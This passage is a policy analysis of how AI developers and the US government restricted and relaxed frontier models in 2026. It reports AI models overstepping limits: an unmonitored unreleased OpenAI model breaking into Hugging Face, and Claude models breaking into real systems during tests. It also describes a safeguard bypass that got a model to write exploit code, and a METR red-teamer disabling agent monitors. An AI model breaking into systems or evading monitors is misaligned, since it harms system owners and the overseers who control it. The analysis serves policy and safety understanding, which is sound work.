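Anthropic has moved towards arguing about overall risk. On misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic still compares each new model with a threshold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that the company can respond before a model reaches one. If a model does reach a critical level for misuse,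 the framework calls for a safety case before wide release.

Developers still have to produce evidence, but more and more of it concerns safeguards. This shift was probably unavoidable, because developers can try to show that a model lacks a capability only while there is real doubt about whether it has it. By 2026 there was little doubt that models could hack.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

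Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking skill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a successor, released on 9 June in two versions that use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

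Without its filters, the successor, Mythos 5, was at least as dangerous as the earlier model. Anthropic said it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The company said the change since April was that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

This kind of easing differs from that in chemicals and medical devices. The NIH relaxed its rules for *E. coli* K-12 because evidence showed that the strain was harmless. Anthropic concluded that the model was dangerous but that most people could use it safely if a filter blocked the dangerous capabilities. The case for wide access therefore depends on the filter continuing to work.

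Anthropic restricted the new capability in Fable 5 but left most of the model available. When a filter detects a restricted request, it passes the request to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer who asks Fable 5 for an exploit may get an answer from Opus or a refusal, but can use Fable 5 again for the next task.

| Date in 2026 | What the public could use | What selected organisations could use |
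|---|---|---|
| April | Nothing | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with almost all biology and much cybersecurity work blocked | Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 with an additional cybersecurity filter | Mythos 5, at first only in the United States |
| 7 August | Fable 5 with far fewer blocks on everyday biology | Mythos 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may find software flaws but not write exploits for them | Mythos 5.1 |
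| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

The July entry followed a suspension caused by US export controls. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November models kept the same split, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through two expanded verification programmes.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The filters block clearly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that an attacker or a defender might make. They also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, a group Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

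Suppose a filter examines 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. At a lenient setting, it blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and 100 of the 9,900 harmless ones. At a strict setting, it blocks 99 of the dangerous requests and 1,000 of the harmless ones. The strict setting stops nine more dangerous requests but also blocks 900 more harmless ones. It is worth using if answering a dangerous request does, on average, more than 100 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

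The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would defeat the purpose of the margin. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but it thought that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

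At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users far more than others. A virologist would have triggered them in almost every session, while a novelist might never have done so.

### How the filters changed

Anthropic first made the filters stricter. After Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, the company trained a new filter that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted this extra blocking even though it considered the bypass minor and the work it allowed routine for defenders.

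Anthropic eased its controls on biology questions after launching Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all of these questions at launch because refining the filter first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the filter's rules to allow harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the filter. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a less capable model. Users could now ask about symptoms or laboratory results, but Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, so professional biologists could not use it for most of their research.

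Anthropic eased the controls on Fable 5 because it had a more accurate filter. It had not found that the model was safer than it first thought. In the same announcement, it said its assessments showed that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the drop came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, rather than from more accurate filters. Anthropic reasoned that finding flaws helps defenders. The capability was also less unusual by then, since GLM-5.3 had caught up with Fable 5 at finding known flaws. Anthropic still blocked the model from writing exploits.

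The public gained access to more of the model's abilities as the underlying model improved. Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos 5 at the biology that worried Anthropic, and it had the strongest hacking skills of any model the company had released. Anthropic judged that it still fell short of the next risk tier for biology and kept it in the lower risk category for cybersecurity.

The August and September announcements give figures for how much these changes reduced blocked requests, but not for how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1, and nobody found a jailbreak of critical severity. Customers complain when a filter blocks harmless work, but attackers who get an answer have good reason to keep quiet, so a developer that adjusts its filters in response to complaints will tend to loosen them.

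### When more evidence raised the rating

Further testing can confirm a suspected capability, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI warned that the model, then in development, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it did, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

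Two days later, OpenAI released it widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. As with Fable 5, the highest rating the company had ever given a model determined which safeguards it needed but did not prevent its public release.

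OpenAI had a recent reason for caution, because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Any default triggered by the developer's own estimate has this weakness, since a model the developer underestimates never comes under the strict controls.

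OpenAI responded by making monitoring compulsory for a broad class of models, those at least as capable as one called Sol. Automated classifiers now check every token (a word or piece of a word) that these models produce during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The classifiers are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and add about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. It based this claim on tests it ran after it knew what the model had done, so they are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle a different attack.

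### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model trains in a sealed environment with no live internet access. If monitors detect that it has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The company reviews the model before its own employees may use it, then tests its alignment and monitors its behavior. It reviews the model again before release, when the safeguards must also address misuse by outsiders.

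Staged reviews start controls well before release, as METR wanted in 2025, and let a company learn from its own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The restriction led directly to better evidence, because OpenAI did not know which tests it needed until people had used the model.

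The evidence standard for these reviews is unfinished. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

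### Has any developer lowered a rating?

No developer appears to have formally lowered a model's rating after new evidence. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold, but there is no sign that it did. Its decisions on Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 were not downgrades, because those models had never been placed at the higher level.

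One likely reason is that developers replace models too quickly. Hong and colleagues published their biology trial of mid-2025 chatbots in February 2026, when developers were already selling newer ones. A company gains little from proving that last year's model was harmless. The ASL-3 filters were also narrow, so removing them would have benefited Anthropic little even if the tests had been cheap. Wide access to Fable 5 was worth a great deal, and a better filter was the quickest way to provide it, so Anthropic assigned its staff to improving the filter.

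These defaults have led to much more work on safeguards than on whether the original fear was justified. This matters little for hacking, because nobody seriously doubts the capability. In biology, it leaves open whether the chatbots of 2025 gave novices real help. If they didn't, the filters on them prevented nothing, and the companies' own decisions would never have shown that.

### Judging their own cases

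The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American policy organisation, credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including unflattering facts. It objects that OpenAI created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold and did the assessment itself, so outsiders cannot tell how the rating compares with another developer's. The institute wants a public registry that records which systems have crossed important thresholds, the tests behind each classification and the safeguards required.

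AI companies that set their own risk thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, since early thresholds were often vague. But they can also change a model's classification without any new evidence about the model, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have made the same change if the model had been well below the old threshold.

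AI companies say they increasingly let outsiders check their models and safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It says government researchers who tested Fable 5's filters found them extraordinarily strong.

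Outside assessors can catch honest mistakes like the one that left the Hugging Face model unmonitored. They help less if a company understands the risk and accepts it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, the company's leaders can overrule their own safety advisers. Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, and in doing so concedes much of the critics' case. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want equal rules, because they would protect careful companies from losing customers to less careful competitors.

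## What happened when Washington restricted new models in 2026?

Until June 2026, American AI developers decided for themselves when to restrict a new model. That month the federal government forced one company to withdraw a model it had just released and persuaded another to limit its launch. President Trump had recently signed an executive order which stated that it did not authorise a licensing system.

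### A voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order deals mainly with hacking. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to use the model early.

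The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before public release. A model could therefore go through government review in a month and then stay with the partners indefinitely. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, and the final version doesn't specify what happens to a developer that doesn't take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

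The order includes a disclaimer that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Three days after release

Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model before releasing it on 9 June as Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone.

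*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, a notice that a single company now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

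The legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never gets the weights. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the question may remain unsettled.

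Export law was also a poor fit for the alleged danger. If Fable 5's safeguards had a serious fault, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left every American user with access. It would also have shut out some of the company's own researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic might have needed them to fix the fault.

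### The disputed bypass

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon.

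Anthropic called it a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work. The company tested other models on the same flaws, and many weaker ones could find them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight other models it listed could also write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

The two sides disagreed about how much harm the order could prevent. If anyone could get the same help from a model already on sale, the order could prevent almost none, and withdrawing the model for a few weeks was not worthwhile. If Sacks was right, the withdrawal may have been justified.

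Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about the bypass. A method that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find flaws that other models miss. Anthropic said the method did not unlock that ability, but outsiders cannot easily check because neither Amazon's report nor the detailed test results appear to be public.

Anthropic's new filter blocks nearly every attempt to use the reported technique, but a different technique might get past it more often. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought highly of both. This is a reason to doubt that the order was necessary.

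On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials could see exactly who would use it.

It is unclear what changed the government's mind. If it was the comparison with weaker models, the next developer should test whether its model adds anything to what people can already do. If it was the new filter, the developer should block the reported technique as quickly as possible, even if the technique is harmless. With the second approach, developers could end up adding a filter for each new complaint while learning little about the model's overall safety.

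### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- Early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- Quick warnings about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and a chance to test the new safeguards that follow.
- Dedicated staff and computing power for joint research.
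- Work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so they were not necessarily conditions for lifting the controls. They also omit numbers a regulator would want, such as how many hours "quickly" meant and how much computing power Anthropic would provide.

The company also proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

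| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Even experts can work significantly faster |
| Breadth | The method works only for narrow tasks | The same method works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
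| Discoverability | Finding the method takes specialist knowledge | The method is already widely known online |

The bypass that Amazon found would score low for capability gain, based on Anthropic's evidence. If both sides had already accepted the scale, they could at least have argued about a specific test result.

The June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores. Suppose each criterion scores from 0 to 3. One bypass gives experts powerful new abilities for many kinds of attack, but it is hard to use and secret, so it scores 3, 3, 0 and 0. Another helps with only one narrow task that any public model can do, but it works first time and is widely known, so it scores 0, 0, 3 and 3. If the scores are added, both total 6, although only the first bypass could do much new harm. It would be better to consider capability gain first and largely ignore the other criteria if there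 is no gain.

Anthropic proposed the scale mainly to guide its own response, with immediate countermeasures for the most severe cases. Even with a good scale, a government would still have to decide which score justified withdrawing a model from all users.

### OpenAI's limited launch

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

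Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But OpenAI had planned an open launch, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the most powerful version, Sol, had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete attack on its own. OpenAI rated it below the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company also reported spending more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A commenter in the 2023 debate about burdens of proof had predicted this kind of evidence. It shows that OpenAI searched hard, but not how likely an attacker is to succeed.

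CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* confirms that OpenAI released all three versions of GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Neither side appears to have published any conditions for the release.

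### The cost to defenders and foreign users

Security teams lost access to both companies' best public models for part of the summer. OpenAI argued that limited access kept its tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them. Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 than its American ones because the company was still negotiating their access when the export controls ended.

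The immediate loss was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Defenders went without the new models' added capabilities for two or three weeks. The same order would do far more damage if it restricted a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

The June order may do lasting damage to foreign buyers' trust in American AI. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the order undercut a government programme, begun in July 2025, that helps American companies sell complete AI systems to allies. Foreign buyers now know that Washington can cut off an American model on a Friday evening. Some may prefer an open Chinese model, which nobody can switch off remotely. If enough of them do, restrictions on American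 models will prevent less harm.

### Was this a strict default?

In practice, both companies bore the burden of persuasion, because their models stayed restricted until officials were satisfied. That is the central feature of default high-risk treatment, but most of the other parts were missing:

| Part of the rule | Executive order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified benchmark | A report of a bypass | A White House request |
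| Starting controls | Government access, then trusted partners | No foreign users, so in practice no users | About 20 approved companies |
| Published evidence standard | None | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None after the 30 days of access | None | None |

The Fable 5 case was closer to a free start followed by an emergency withdrawal. Anthropic released the model without needing anyone's permission, and the government acted on a complaint. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 came before its public launch, so that case looks more like a strict default.

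A consistent trigger for the restrictions is hard to find. According to Quartz, OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5, which could explain why the government restricted both models. But the government left GPT-5.5 on sale, even though Anthropic's tests indicated that it could do everything described in Amazon's report.

The analyst Dean Ball, who had earlier argued alongside Ramakrishnan for regulating companies rather than models, saw the executive order as the start of an involuntary licensing system. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a licence required.

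This uncertainty weakens the argument that putting the burden on developers makes them test. A developer that can't tell which results matter to the government has an incentive to spend less on testing and more on meeting with officials in Washington. The government decided quickly, in 18 days for Fable 5 and less than two weeks for GPT-5.6, far faster than the EPA usually decides on a new chemical. But developers could not have counted on that speed in advance.

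### The secret framework

The administration had finished its voluntary framework by 3 August, when an official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 9 September, a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety rules. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some points that remained unclear, such as which models it covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

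The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on published test questions, and some questions might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, and the executive order required secrecy only for the benchmark. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal, while keeping the test questions secret.

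The reviews continued through the autumn. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google announced that model on 28 October and gave it first to cyber defenders while taking part in the government's voluntary testing. Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

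Gemini 4 Carbon spent 13 days in limited release, the same as GPT-5.6. That may be a coincidence, and Google may have chosen to start with defenders without pressure. Nothing public shows whether Google or OpenAI had to make the same commitments as Anthropic, or whether Anthropic's later models received the terms set for Fable 5. The FDA publishes the requirements that follow from its first decision on a new type of device, but only companies that have been through one of these AI reviews know what it involves, which gives them an advantage over newcomers.

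### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

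The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the following deadlines, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

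The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also choose their own auditors, an arrangement AI Frontiers opposed when it argued for compulsory insurance.

Curi reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, believes audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law and can rival traditional government oversight. Those consequences could discourage a company from misleading its investors. But securities law protects investors, not the victims of a cyberattack, so a company that told its shareholders the truth about a dangerous model could still release it.

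The accord does not specify when a model should start under restrictions or what evidence would justify lifting them. It could still improve the evidence if the auditors are free to report bad news and someone outside the company reads their reports.

### Who should have to persuade whom?

The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, welcomed the executive order's rejection of mandatory licensing. But in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout warned that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and become a bottleneck that only rich companies could get through. Ten days later the government forced a model off the market, though it used export law rather than the review. Stout also argued that models improve gradually at finding software flaws, which would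 make a review of each release less useful. However, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in writing exploits.

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, was more worried about whether the government could carry out the tests. Its *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the tests, had lost a third of its staff. It was also unclear what would happen if the testers didn't finish within the 30 days, or if they disagreed with the developer. The center wants Congress to set testing standards, and notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test AI models and perhaps license them.

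Conner argues against secret presidential control at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An administration could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. The suspicion that favouritism influenced the Fable 5 order is unproven but understandable, because the Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review the decision.

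ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* offers the most detailed alternative. It would apply only to developers that have started or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In an emergency, a senior official could halt a model immediately. The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. The halt would also end if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

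Under these rules, the order of 12 June would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court. A judge would then have examined Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply. On the public evidence, the government would probably have struggled, since a halt prevents little harm if weaker models can do the same thing. It may have had stronger evidence that it did not want to publish, but it would have had to show it to the judge.

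The burden on the government applies only to emergency halts. ARI would also have federal examiners check each developer against minimum safety standards, and it says development or deployment should stop during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The argument over Fable 5 was this kind of dispute, so the ordinary rules might have kept the model off the market after the emergency order lapsed, with the developer bearing the cost of the delay. Much would depend on who could declare a dispute and how quickly the regulator had to settle it.

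## What evidence should be enough to relax controls?

The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without publishing what had persuaded it. To set a standard in advance, a regulator would first have to ask what the developer is claiming. The developer can claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that the capability adds little to what people can already do, or that safeguards contain it. Evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, evidence that a filter works perfectly doesn't show that the model behind it can't write exploits.

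| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Failure on hard, relevant tasks, despite serious efforts to make it succeed | A better prompt, a new tool or more thinking time that lets it succeed |
| The capability adds little to existing tools | A comparison of similar people working with and without the model | A study in which other users, or better-trained ones, gain a lot |
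| Safeguards contain the capability | Attacks by skilled testers on the whole system, including its monitoring | A jailbreak, stolen weights or a weakened safeguard |

Showing that a model lacks a capability is easiest when the model is nowhere near having it. As models improve, testers run out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this was a judgement based on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the tests.

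A developer who claims that a capability adds little needs to compare it with a fixed set of older tools. If developers compare each model only with the previous one, small gains accumulate, as they can when medical device makers compare new devices with recently cleared ones.

Claims about safeguards often depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. According to a June progress report by METR (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. Those same monitors would no longer be enough if a later model could plan an attack without writing anything down.

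### What "no failures found" means

Testers often report that they tried to get past a model's safeguards and never succeeded. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all n attempts fail, the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/n.

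If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 1%. If the public later makes 10,000 similar attempts, as many as 100 could succeed. Lowering the limit to one success in 10,000 would require about 30,000 attempts without a success.

The US space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in 1986. By itself, that record was consistent with a failure rate of up to 12% per flight. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the disaster and warned that a fault that had not yet caused a catastrophe could cause one the next time.

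The formula also assumes that testers notice every success. If they notice only half, the limit after 300 attempts doubles to 2%. They may also search in the wrong place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The scan did not cover another set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth.

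Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and most of the others probably came from runs in which the model had no route to a real system. Counting those runs makes break-ins look rarer, so a rate of four incidents in 481 million does not show how often a model with internet access would attempt one.

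Attackers also break the assumption of independence, because they change their approach after a failure and can repeat or publish a success. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten techniques, each tried 30 times, and that each technique either always works or never does. The testers have then made only ten independent attempts. They can conclude only that fewer than 26% of such techniques work, which is a much weaker limit than 1%.

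If 5% of techniques work, an attacker who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. A regulator therefore needs to know how many different techniques the testers tried, how skilled they were and how long they had. The chip time that OpenAI spent searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol can't be converted into a number of techniques, because nobody outside the company knows how many distinct ideas the search covered.

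### What the novice trial can prove

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues was unusually careful. They registered the design and main outcome before it began, and the assessors did not know which participants had used AI. The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. To complete the core sequence, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

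Few people managed all three, and the group with AI did no better than the group without it. On separate parts of the work, AI looked more useful:

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew the cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Participants with AI also successfully grew cells about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate for a typical task had a lower limit of 0.74 and an upper limit of 2.62 times the success rate without AI. The upper limit was the same for the core sequence.

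A null result from a trial of this size, with 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, is weak evidence that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%, a trial needs about 140 people in each group, and for a rise from 5% to 10% it needs about 435 in each.

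A regulator who accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety would reward small trials. With ten people in each group, even a threefold effect would almost never reach significance. The standard should instead require the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect to fall below a stated limit. A developer could meet it only by running a large enough trial.

Even a large trial of mid-2025 models would have become outdated quickly, since OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while this trial was still running. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. They also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

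How long the result stays valid depends on why the novices failed. They struggled partly because they lacked practical skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. But in the DNA task, the models also often recommended incorrect sequences and reagents. A regulator could test each new model on those recommendations alone, which would take days rather than months, and stop relying on the trial once models got them right. By August 2026, when Anthropic warned of significant uplift from the model behind Fable 5, a trial of 2025 chatbots was no basis for easing controls on the newest models.

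### From affirmative safety to safety cases

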